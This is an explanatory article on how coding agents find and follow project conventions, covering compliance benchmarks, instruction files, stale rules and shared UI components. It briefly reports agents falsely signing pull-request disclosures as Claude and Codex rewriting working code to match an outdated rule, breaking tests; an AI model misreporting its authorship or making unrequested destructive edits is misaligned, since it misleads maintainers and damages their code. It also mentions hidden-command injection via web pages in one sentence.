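Enforcing a convention costs time, because someone has to write the rule or check, keep it up to date and deal with false alarms. The benefit is roughly the number of new places where the convention applies, multiplied by the chance that an agent breaks it, the chance that nobody notices in time, and the cost of each miss. Suppose agents leave out the permission check in only 2% of new functions for deleting records. Across 40 independent functions, the chance that at least one is unprotected is:

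```
1 - 0.98^40 = 0.55
```

A single unprotected function could cost a company far more than the day it takes to write a test covering all 40. Steps that protect data, check permissions or handle bad input are therefore worth enforcing even if agents rarely leave them out. The tests that come with a new feature are unlikely to catch a missing step, as the Tiktoken case shows.

Whether a cosmetic convention is worth enforcing depends almost entirely on how much effort enforcement takes. An extra pair of brackets does no harm, so it isn't worth a paragraph of instructions or a reviewer's attention. But if a program can correct the brackets automatically, a team might as well run it, since people otherwise spend time correcting them by hand.

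Duplicated code is harder to judge because some copies are justified. A team should start with code that must change everywhere at once, such as a tax calculation or a date format, and leave alone code that only happens to look similar. The evidence doesn't support enforcing limits on complexity or length just to help agents that later work on the code, although people may still find shorter functions easier to read.

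The priority of a difference that users see should depend on what a mistaken click can do. In the application with 40 delete controls, permission checks come first, followed by a confirmation step or an "Undo" link for anything a user can't easily recreate. Consistent labels come next, so that a search for "Delete" finds every control. The three shades of red can wait, unless the team can fix them all by defining the colour once.

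## Whether agents find and follow documented rules

A team that wants to enforce a convention usually starts by writing it down. The written rule then has to reach the agent, and the agent has to apply it everywhere it should. Suppose the company with the 40 delete controls adds a line to its developer guide requiring a confirmation step for every deletion. That rule can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What happens |
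|---|---|
| The agent never opens the rule | It writes a delete button without looking at the guide |
| The agent opens the rule but gets only part of the text | The harness shortens the long guide and drops the middle, where the rule is |
| The agent reads the rule but doesn't apply it | The rule is in its context, but the new button deletes at once |
| The agent applies the rule in some places only | Two of three new buttons ask for confirmation |

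The remedies differ. Firmer wording might help with a rule that agents read and ignore, but it does nothing for one they never open.

### 823 rules and 500 tasks

Dang and colleagues turned their 823 rules from 12 Python projects into a benchmark called SWE-CC, which measures how well agents follow a project's rules. Claude Opus 5 had extracted 1,759 rules from the projects' documentation, and the team kept the mandatory ones that leave evidence a program can inspect. Claude then wrote a small program to check each rule. For example, the mathematics library SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so the program for that rule counts the characters in the first line of each of the agent's commit messages. If the agent made no commit, the rule doesn't apply.

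The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules that the agent followed, excluding those the program couldn't judge. It can be misleadingly high for an agent that does very little. In one example from the paper, six rules applied to a one-line commit with no pull request text, and it satisfied all of them, while a much fuller contribution satisfied 23 out of 24.

The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports. Besides fixing the bug, the agent had to commit its work and write a pull request description. Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) attempted every task in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, under two conditions, for a total of 8,000 runs. In one condition, the task description included the web address of the project's guidelines and an instruction to fetch and read them before starting. In the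 other, it included an instruction to read a local file that listed the project's rules.

| Average over models and harnesses | Web address | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that tried to fetch the guidelines, or opened the file | 28.9% | 91.6% |
| Runs that retrieved any text from the guidelines | 12.6% | – |
| Compliance rate | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Tasks solved | 82.8% | 82.2% |

When agents had to fetch the rules themselves, they broke 43.1% of those that applied. Even in runs that solved the task, they broke an average of 7.7 rules. The Django agent, for example, wrote `assertTrue` instead of `assertIs`. The local file raised compliance by about nine percentage points but barely changed how many bugs the agents fixed.

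### Rules that never reached the agent

The instruction to fetch the guidelines was explicit and in bold type, but in 71% of runs the agent didn't try to fetch them. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 76% of its OpenHands runs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in under 4% of its runs in either harness.

More than half of the attempts then produced no text from the rules. Some agents mishandled the page they received, for example because they failed on characters outside the basic English alphabet. In other cases, the harness removed part of the text. By default, mini-SWE-agent shortens any command output longer than 10,000 characters by removing the middle, so an agent can open a long guide and never see most of it. The researchers switched this limit off for their local file, and agents that opened the file received 99.6% of it on average. If a team uses a similar harness with the limit on, its agents may receive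 less of a long guide.

Agents look for rules even less often when nobody mentions them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents 106 issues from 49 projects that have rules about AI-written contributions. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the harness did not automatically load the file containing the relevant rules, agents opened it in 12 of 347 runs. In 242 of the 248 violations in the unaided runs, the agent never opened the file.

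So most of the 57% compliance in SWE-CC occurred because the agent's habits, or the code around it, happened to match the rules. In seven out of eight runs, the agent retrieved no rules and still satisfied more than half of them.

### Rules the agent read but didn't apply

The local file mostly solved the access problem, but it prevented only about a fifth of the violations. The gain depended on reading the file. In mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2.5 opened it in 43% of runs and improved by one point, while GPT-5.6 Luna opened it in every run and improved by 16 points. Even with the file, the agents broke about a third of the applicable rules.

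How much the file helped depended on the type of rule. These are the compliance rates in OpenHands, and mini-SWE-agent showed much the same pattern:

| Type of rule | Example | Web address | Local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Write the subject in the past tense and end it with a full stop | 63% | 90% |
| Pull requests and releases | Add an entry to the list of changes | 40% | 59% |
| Code quality | Pass the project's formatters and linters | 42% | 54% |
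| Use of AI | Disclose any AI tools and what they were for | 21% | 31% |
| Tests | Name test files `test_*.py` or `*_test.py` | 71% | 75% |
| Language and framework style | Don't raise the bare `Exception` class | 84% | 86% |
| Documentation | Describe every public function in a docstring | 62% | 63% |
| Specialised changes | Keep data files in the repository under about 100 kB | 73% | 69% |

Agents had little room to improve on style rules, many of which describe ordinary good Python that a model writes anyway. They improved most on commit rules, probably because these are arbitrary but easy to follow. Django's convention is to write commit subjects in the past tense with a full stop, the opposite of most other projects. An agent working from habit will get this wrong, but once it knows the rule, it only has to change one line.

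Compliance remained lowest for rules on AI use in both conditions. Part of the reason is that some rules require something of a human, such as certifying that a person has read and understood the change, which an agent working alone can't truthfully do. Only 18 of the 823 rules are of this kind, but most of them are about AI, and they could considerably lower the average for a category of just 37 rules. Agents also left out plain disclosures that they could easily have written.

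These rules also raise the headline figure of 43% considerably, because they apply to nearly every task. The published rates and counts imply that they account for about 39% of all violations in the web-address condition. Excluding them, agents broke about 33% of applicable rules. For rules about the code, tests and documentation alone, the figure is about 25%. That is still a lot of broken conventions, but 43% overstates how often agents write non-conforming code.

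The same caution applies to the paper's finding that half of the violations in solved tasks were in how the agent worked, such as skipping the test suite before committing, rather than in what it delivered. The paper also puts disclosure rules in this group, so many of these violations may be just a missing sentence in the pull request.

Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the checking programs and judged about 87% to be correct, after weighting by project. Most of the programs only approximate their rule. For example, the one for Django's past-tense rule looks for verbs that end in "-ed" or appear on a list of irregular forms. Restricting the analysis to the 294 exact programs changed no compliance rate by more than 4.7 points, so approximation doesn't explain the result. In the code-quality category, though, the programs could check only 27% of the applicable rules. Because the tasks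 were all bug fixes, nearly half of them from Django, 304 of the rules never applied.

Yang and colleagues removed the search problem more directly, by quoting the exact rule in an instruction file that the harness loads. The effect again depended on what the rule required:

| Rule | Compliance without help | With the rule quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% |
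| Don't submit AI-written work | 0% | 0–10% |

Disclosure rose sharply for three of the four agents. Some disclosures were false, however, with agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex or DeepSeek signing their work as Claude. Quoting the rule on running checks made no real difference to any agent. (The paper's summary suggests that it did, but its own results show an improvement only after a message telling the agent which rule it had broken.)

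The agents' near-total failure to respect bans on AI contributions is harder to interpret. The user had asked for a fix, so obeying the ban meant refusing the task, which is a much sharper conflict than a rule about date formats creates. The agents also worked in a closed copy of the project and only prepared a pull request, which a person could still have decided not to send.

### Rules the agent applied in some places only

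An agent can know a rule, follow it in one function and forget it in the next. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested a rule that has to hold everywhere. They took 86 tasks from 10 projects and added one line to the end of each project's real instruction file. It required the agent to put a comment at the top of every Python function it added or changed:

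```python
def invoice_total(invoice):
    # @tracked
    return sum(line.amount for line in invoice.lines)
```

A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. Depending on the rule's wording, Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, never got above 21%.

This is a strict standard. Suppose a session changes three functions and the agent marks each with an independent probability of 92%. The chance that it marks all three is:

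```
0.92^3 = 0.78
```

So the best result for Opus 5 could come from an agent that rarely forgets, or from one that marks everything in most sessions and nothing in the rest. The published rates don't distinguish between the two, but the difference matters to a team because scattered omissions are harder to spot in review than a session in which the agent ignored the rule altogether.

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) has clearer examples of partial work, though they involve the requirements of a task rather than a standing rule. In one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 had to extend a phone app's sharing feature in at least five places but changed only one. Incomplete changes across several files affected 4% to 7% of tasks on average.

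### Instruction files in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents treat the rules that teams write for their own use, which benchmarks can't show. The study covers 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 public repositories. It matched each commit to the version of the project's instruction file in force at the time, for a total of 621 versions. The harnesses normally load these files automatically, so the agents should have had the rules in their context.

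A language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote scripts to check them. Most instructions dropped out along the way:

| Stage | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model extracted | 14,902 |
| Explicit, actionable and checkable from the files or commit | 6,552 |
| With an accepted checking script | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

An instruction such as "run the linter" fell out early, because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it.

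On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

Small samples exaggerate this split. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had just one, which can only give a score of 0% or 100%. But small samples can't account for all of it. If agents followed every instruction with the same 60% probability, the share of instructions with a perfect or a zero record after five commits would be:

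```
0.6^5 + 0.4^5 = 0.09
```

Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, the actual share was 86%.

Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 94 by hand, only 67 (71.3%) faithfully tested their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example as the rule. If an instruction file says to name tests after the module, "such as `test_invoice.py`", a script might require that exact filename and fail every commit without it. Other scripts pass almost anything. Either way, the script tends to repeat its mistake on every commit, which pushes the instruction's score to 0% or 100%. The scripts also read whole files, not just the changed lines, so one old violation can count against an agent each time it edits the file. The split between rules that agents always follow and rules they never follow is probably real, but smaller than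 the scores make it look.

The study also doesn't show what agents would have done without the instructions. If a file specifies a naming style that the model would have used anyway, every commit counts as compliant even though the instruction had no effect.

The results by category are also tentative. The average was 63.6% for implementation details, 49.2% for testing, 38.2% for architecture and 34.0% for development process, which includes branches and commit formats. Architecture and process had the lowest averages of the categories with more than a handful of instructions, but architecture had only 40 instructions and process only 50. When Voria and colleagues left out instructions with few commits, only the gap between implementation details and testing stayed significant. SWE-CC partly supports the general order, since its agents also did better on code style than on pull requests.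 But they did very well on commit messages once they had read the rules, which doesn't fit the low average for process.

Copilot followed 66% of its instructions on average, compared with 52% for Claude Code and 51% for Codex. The three tools worked in different projects with different kinds of rules, so these figures don't show that Copilot is better at following instructions. The study also doesn't separate the results by underlying model.

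### Why a single rule did so much better

All of this seems to contradict the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which agents followed a single written rule almost every time, even against all the existing code. The conditions were very different, though, and so was the definition of success:

| Experiment | How the rule reached the agent | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol | In the task, or in a file the harness loaded | Runs that followed one rule in one place | 98–100% |
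| Tsuchida and colleagues, Opus 5 | In a file the harness loaded | Sessions that followed one rule in every function | 64–78% |
| Dang and colleagues, four models | In a local file the agent had to open | Applicable rules that agents followed | 66% |
| Dang and colleagues, four models | On a website the agent had to visit | Applicable rules that agents followed | 57% |

Differences in access to the rules explain part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues tested rules that were already in the agent's context, and they note that they didn't measure whether an agent would find a rule itself. SWE-CC shows that agents often fail to find rules on their own.

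The number of rules matters too, but it can't fully explain the violations. In SWE-CC, about 23 rules applied to a typical run with the local file. If agents had followed each rule 98% of the time, they would have broken about one every two runs. They broke 6.6 per run, even when they solved the task. *OctoBench* (2026), which tested eight models on 217 tasks with an average of 33 checks each, also found a consistent gap between solving the task and following the rules. Tsuchida and colleagues cite compliance rates of 80% to 86% from that benchmark, or about five to seven failed checks per task.

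Something must therefore make agents less likely to follow each individual rule. One possible cause is whether the rule says it takes priority over existing code, as Zhu and colleagues' rule always did. Another is the difference between models, since no model appears in more than one of the experiments in the table. A weaker model might well do worse under any conditions. But Opus 5, a recent model, still failed in at least a fifth of sessions, even though it had only one added rule to follow, in a file that was already loaded.

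The most likely explanation may be how closely the rule is tied to the task. In the single-rule trials, the agent had to choose a format for an identification number to finish the task, and the rule told it which one to use. But an agent can fix a bug without adding a tracking comment, a changelog entry or a disclosure. The commit rules in SWE-CC fit this pattern. The agent had to write a commit message anyway, and it complied about 90% of the time when the rules were in a local file. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit every category.

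A written rule may work better for some features of a delete button than for others. Every button needs a colour and a label, so an agent with the rule in its context will probably use the right ones. But a delete button works without a confirmation step, so the agent may leave it out, and a user could then delete an invoice by accident.

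## How the length, wording and age of instruction files affect compliance

Agents break many of the rules they have read, so teams try to improve compliance by shortening the instruction file, moving the important rules to the top or writing them in capitals. In experiments so far, file length and rule position have made no detectable difference. An outdated rule does more damage, because agents usually follow it even when they notice that the code no longer does.

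### What teams write

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder. The median project's instructions had 818 words, but a tenth of projects had more than 3,010. Of the projects with instructions, 74.4% had rules on code conventions, 72.6% on building and releasing the software, and 67.3% on how the agent should work. These last three percentages are rough, because language models sorted the statements by subject, and when Zarzycki checked 60 statements by hand, he agreed with the models' subject areas at most half the time.

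Here is a poor instruction file for the application with 40 delete controls:

```
This is a modern web application with a clean architecture.
- Write clean, readable code.
- Indent with two spaces and sort the imports.
- Report errors with print().
- Be careful with deletions.
- See docs/ui.md.
```

And here is a better one:

```
- Ask for confirmation before deleting anything except a comment.
  Users have deleted invoices by accident.
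- Start every delete endpoint with require_permission("delete").
- Show dates with formatDate. Files for the accounting program
  keep the form 2026-12-05.
- Before you change a delete control, read docs/ui.md for the
  approved labels and colours.
- Run only the tests for the page you changed. The full set
  takes 20 minutes.
```

Most of the first file could apply to any project, and none of it would help an agent choose between two working delete buttons. An agent can't tell when to open `docs/ui.md`. The line about `print()` became outdated when the team switched to a logging library, but nobody has removed it. Each line of the second file settles a choice that an agent could easily get wrong.

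### Length, position and number of rules

An extra rule can do harm in several ways. It uses context, although 3,010 words of instructions take up only about 4,000 tokens, less than 2% of a 256,000-token context. It competes with the other rules for the model's attention and may contradict one of them. Obeying it may also make the agent do extra work for little benefit.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to keep each file under 200 lines because longer ones "reduce adherence". *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, with 50 sessions for each version of the instructions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to start every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, which is almost the same rule that Tsuchida and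 colleagues used.

| What varied | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of instruction files | one, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | absent, present | 64%, 64% |

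None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The data favour no effect by roughly ten to one for length and twenty to one for contradiction. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker and doesn't rule out effects of up to about six percentage points.

McMillan counted compliance with only one rule, so a longer file could have led agents to break more of its other rules. The experiment also tested files of no more than 500 lines, while dos Santos and colleagues found a real file with 1,477 lines.

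All of McMillan's sessions used Claude Code, and other agents may respond differently. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a rules file with four coding agents and found that its effect depended on the agent.

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 between 0 and 50 rules on 58 bug-fixing tasks. The agent solved 60.3% of the tasks with no rules and 66.7% with 50, which was not a significant difference. The 50 rules therefore didn't get in the way of fixing bugs, but the researchers didn't check whether the agent followed them, so the experiment can't show how compliance changes as rules are added.

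### Compliance during a session

In McMillan's experiment, the task affected compliance more than any feature of the instruction file did. Agents added the comment to 71% of functions when building an analytics page, but to 45% when reorganising an existing sidebar.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. With each further function that an agent wrote, the odds that it would include the comment dropped by an average of 5.6%. Suppose the chance is 80% for the first function, which means odds of 4 to 1. By the eleventh function, the odds would be:

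```
4 × 0.944^10 = 2.25
```

That is a chance of about 69%. The decline varied by task and type of file, though. It didn't appear overall in a task to add a login system. In the analytics task, compliance in files for interface components fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the 16th to 23rd, but it stayed high throughout in files for pages and layouts.

McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the results, so it needs a separate test. Still, it gives some idea of whether agents miss a rule occasionally or ignore it for a whole session, which the rates from Tsuchida and colleagues didn't show. Agents that had already missed one function still marked 55% of the later ones, so omissions were often scattered, at least with these older models. Each session had only one request, so the results may not apply to long conversations in which a person keeps adding tasks.

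### Wording

The wording of a rule can greatly affect compliance, as the wide range for Claude Sonnet 5 in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues shows. However, most general advice on phrasing has little evidence behind it. Zarzycki writes that the effect of reasons and emphasis on agents "remains open", and 74.0% of the directives in Zarzycki's census give no reason.

Zhang and colleagues recommend, as a general principle, writing prohibitions instead of positive instructions. They started with 18 rules, removed one at a time and had the agent attempt 35 tasks. By their threshold, three rules helped, all of them prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and four hurt, all of them positive instructions such as "follow code style".

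The evidence for this is thin. A rule counted as helpful or harmful if removing it changed the success rate by more than five percentage points, so a difference of two tasks out of 35 was enough. The pattern disappears with a threshold of ten points. Only the rule against refactoring had a significant effect on its own, and that effect would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. Success rate is also a poor measure for conventions, because a rule like "follow code style" is meant to make new code match the project, and an agent could follow it perfectly without fixing any more bugs.

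They also found that randomly chosen rules helped as much as expert-written ones, with both raising the agent's success rate from 50.0% to 63.8%. Much of this apparent benefit may be due to bad luck in the run without rules, in which the agent attempted each task only once. In another of their experiments, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules, averaged over three attempts.

### Rules that no longer match the code

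A team may replace `print()` with a logging library throughout its code but leave a rule to use `print()` in its instruction file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with conflicts like this. In each project, the code consistently used one convention and the instruction file specified another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project, and each feature required four or five choices between the two conventions.

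The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu repeated the experiment with one more sentence in the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the code whenever code and documentation disagreed and to report each conflict.

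| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to how models rank their inputs. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that an attacker can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. The effect of the extra sentence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a direct statement about which source takes priority would probably work even if the explanation were wrong.

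The experiment also suggests that a written rule can override existing code without a statement that it takes priority, a question Zhu and colleagues left open. Xu and Wu's example, "Report warnings and status messages with print()", has no such statement, and agents still obeyed lines like it. Claude Code introduces the file with an emphatic message about following it, but Codex CLI adds no such message and followed the file even more often.

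However, the extra sentence could backfire when a team is halfway through changing a convention. The file may then be right and most of the code out of date, in which case an agent with this sentence would keep copying the old code. None of the 40 projects was like this, since in all of them the code was right and the file was wrong. Correcting the file avoids the problem. The conflicts that agents report show where to start, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs with the sentence in place.

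Outdated instruction files are common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 356 public repositories in which 23.0% had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. Even active projects can be slow to update them. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file continued to specify version 18 for 13 days.

### Task success, cost and speed

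Instruction files don't seem to make agents much better at completing tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. These files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which was not significant, and raised the cost by up to 19%. Files generated by agents had no significant effect on success, on these tasks or on 300 others, and raised the cost by 20% to 23%.

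The extra cost arose partly because the agents followed the files' instructions. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Eight of the 12 files written by developers contained an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

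Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran gpt-5.2-codex on 124 small tasks with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median output fell by 16.6%.

Both results can be right, partly because a faster run isn't necessarily cheaper. In the study by Lulla and colleagues, output made up only about 1% of the tokens in a typical run. Most of the rest was text that the harness sent to the model again at each step, and the median total token count rose by 1.3%. This can't fully explain the difference, because in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote about 20% more reasoning, which is also output, when it had developers' instruction files.

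The tasks and the files probably matter as well. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and chose instruction files that described the project's structure and conventions. Such a file might save time on a small task, while one that requires more testing would add time. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a project whose file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished in 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, and the difference could be due to chance. In another project, the same agent was slower with an instruction file than without one.

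Lulla and colleagues also didn't test whether the agents' changes were correct, so some of the time saved may have come from less careful work. Khatri did test correctness and found no measurable effect on success for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, but with at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could have missed even a large effect.

### Rules that a linter could enforce

Dos Santos and colleagues looked for six problems, which they call smells, in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. The most common was "lint leakage", which means rules written in prose that a linter or formatter could enforce. A language model flagged 62 files for it, and one of the researchers confirmed 58 by hand. Google's adk-python project, for example, told agents to indent by two spaces and keep lines to 80 characters. The maintainers later moved these rules to a separate file that agents load only when they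 need it.

The model that flagged the files was given only their text, not the projects' linter settings. Some of these projects may have had no program checking the rules, and there a written rule is better than nothing. But a team that uses a formatter gains little from repeating its rules in prose, because the formatter correctly indents every line, including any an agent may miss.

The researchers also confirmed contradictions in 16 files. Inkline's instructions gave two locations for new interface components, `packages/ui/components` and `packages/components`. Two sessions could easily follow different instructions and leave the project with two component folders.

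The list of smells comes from 14 advice articles, and dos Santos and colleagues didn't measure how any of the smells affects agents. One smell is having 200 lines or more, which applied to 42 files. McMillan's results give no reason to think that a file of 250 or even 500 lines makes agents less likely to follow a given rule.

### What to put in the file

The evidence best supports short, specific rules for choices where the project differs from an agent's default. Accuracy matters more than length. A team that changes a convention should update the file in the same pull request, because otherwise the old rule will influence agents in almost every new session. The team should also remove contradictions, leave formatting to a formatter, and omit a general overview unless it can show that agents benefit from one.

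No good evidence supports much of the other common advice, such as writing rules in capitals or phrasing them as prohibitions rather than positive instructions. Putting the most important rule first is easy, but any benefit is probably small. None of these studies tested whether agents comply more often when a rule comes with a reason. A reason is still worth adding, because the people who maintain the file need to know why a rule exists before they can decide that it is out of date.

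## Shared components and single definitions

An agent has to reapply a written rule about delete buttons on every page it builds. A team can avoid most of that repetition by writing one delete button that every page uses. *Want Better Design-to-Code Results from Your Coding Agent?*, a blog post by the software consultancy Atomic Object, attributes many almost-right pages to the way people set the task: "we're asking it to make decisions it shouldn't have to make."

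### From forty buttons to one

In React, two of the 40 delete controls might look like this:

```jsx
// orders page
<button style={{ background: "#d32f2f", padding: "8px" }}
        onClick={() => window.confirm("Are you sure?") && deleteOrder(order.id)}>
  Delete
</button>

// invoices page
<button style={{ background: "#dc2626", padding: "6px" }}
        onClick={() => deleteInvoice(invoice.id)}>
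  Remove
</button>
```

When each page has its own delete button, the agent chooses the colour, padding, label, confirmation step and screen reader text separately every time. If it leaves out the screen reader text, a blind user going through a list of 20 orders hears "Delete" 20 times without learning which order each button belongs to. With five choices on each of 40 pages, the application can become inconsistent in 200 places.

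The team could instead define the colour and spacing once, as design tokens, and use them in one component:

```css
:root {
  --color-danger: #d32f2f;
  --space-control: 8px;
}
.delete-button {
  background: var(--color-danger);
  padding: var(--space-control);
}
```

```jsx
function DeleteButton({ name, onDelete }) {
  const ask = () => {
    if (window.confirm(`Delete ${name}?`)) onDelete();
  };
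  return (
    <button className="delete-button" aria-label={`Delete ${name}`} onClick={ask}>
      Delete
    </button>
  );
}
```

The pages then shrink to this:

```jsx
<DeleteButton name={`order ${order.id}`} onDelete={() => deleteOrder(order.id)} />
<DeleteButton name={`invoice ${invoice.id}`} onDelete={() => deleteInvoice(invoice.id)} />
```

The team makes the five choices once, and an agent that builds a new page only has to call `DeleteButton`. The agent can still forget to call it, and the earlier calculation for 40 independent draws applies to these calls too. But a missing call is easier to find than a slightly wrong shade of red, because a developer can search for pages that delete something without using the component.

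The component also includes steps that agents are likely to leave out, so an agent that calls it for the label also gets the confirmation step.

The permission check still has to run on the server, because a button can't enforce it. Comments need their own component, since they disappear at once when deleted and offer "Undo". Somebody also has to convert the existing pages, and if they stop halfway, the next agent will still have hand-made buttons to copy.

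### Where the idea comes from

David Parnas argued for this kind of design in 1972, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. He compared two designs for a program that produces an index. In one, every module worked directly with the lines of text stored in memory, so changing the storage format meant changing every module. In the other, one module handled the storage format and the rest called it. Parnas advised programmers to list the design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and to hide each one inside a module, a practice called information hiding.

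Andrew Hunt and David Thomas named a related principle "don't repeat yourself" in *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999). Under this principle, each piece of knowledge should have one authoritative representation in a system. The principle applies to knowledge rather than text, so a team doesn't have to merge the date formats for customers and for the accounting program just because they look alike.

### Beyond buttons

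The same approach works for choices that have nothing to do with appearance. Each kind of shared definition removes some choices and leaves others to the agent:

| Shared definition | Choice it removes | Choice it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design token | The exact colour or distance | Which token suits the purpose |
| Interface component | Appearance and behaviour | Whether to call it, and with which settings |
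| Error-response function | The format of an error reply | When to report an error, and in what words |
| Restrictive type | Any value outside the permitted set | Which permitted value to use |
| Client generated from a schema | Addresses, field names and data formats | What to do with the reply, or if the request fails |
| Project template or code generator | The starting files and their layout | Everything that agents write afterwards |

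An error-response function can be very short:

```python
def error_reply(code, message):
    return {"error": message}, code
```

If every endpoint calls the same function to build error replies, a programmer can add a reference number to all error replies by editing one line. An agent writing an endpoint still has to notice that a record might be missing and call the function in that case.

A restrictive type makes certain mistakes impossible to write down. This one is in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks types before the program runs:

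```ts
type Safeguard =
  | { kind: "confirm" }
  | { kind: "undo"; seconds: number };
```

If every delete control must have a `Safeguard`, a control with neither a confirmation step nor an "Undo" link will fail the type check. The type doesn't ensure that invoices get the confirmation step they need, though, and it would allow an "Undo" link that lasts zero seconds.

Type checking is useful with coding agents because it reports errors while the agent is still working. A developer writing for LogRocket had Claude Code build a dashboard with Astryx, Meta's component library. The agent looked up 18 components before writing anything and still got four settings wrong, such as using `startIcon` where the component expected `icon`. TypeScript rejected all four before the page first ran.

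Type checks cover only the project's own code, so data from outside needs checking when it arrives. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes requires Codex to validate such data or use typed client libraries, so that its code doesn't rely on guesses about the data's structure. The team lets Codex choose how to validate the data.

A schema is a machine-readable description of the requests a server accepts and what it returns. A generator can turn the schema into functions for calling the server. If those functions are typed, regenerating them would expose the earlier clash over an invoice's renamed `amount` field, because code that uses the old name would fail the type check.

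Templates are weaker than shared functions because a later change to a template doesn't update the files an agent has already made from it, while a change to a shared function affects every caller. Codex built the first version of the OpenAI team's repository from a small set of templates, which determined its initial layout.

### How agents learn what exists

An agent can't use a component it doesn't know about, so several formats and tools now describe design systems to agents. A design system is a company's collection of tokens, components and rules for using them.

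Salesforce's design team invented design tokens, which Banks, Cheran and colleagues (2025), in *Design Tokens Technical Reports 2025.10*, define as the indivisible pieces of a design system. For years each tool stored them in its own format. The first stable version of a common specification came out in October 2025, as announced in the Design Tokens Community Group's *Design Tokens specification reaches first stable version* (2025). A token file in this format might contain:

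```json
{
  "color": {
    "$type": "color",
    "red": {
      "$value": { "colorSpace": "srgb", "components": [0.827, 0.184, 0.184] }
    },
    "danger": { "$value": "{color.red}" }
  }
}
```

Here `danger` is an alias, a token that points to another token. If the company decides that dangerous actions should be orange, it changes the alias, and everything else that is red stays red. Other programs can turn one such file into code for websites, iPhones and Android phones.

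Google's DESIGN.md format, open-sourced in April 2026, combines design tokens with written guidance for agents. *DesignSpecs* (Wei and Maalej, 2026) found 36,906 such files in 15,794 public repositories. Nearly all of the distinct files define colours as tokens, but only 45% define components that way. Many of the others describe components in prose.

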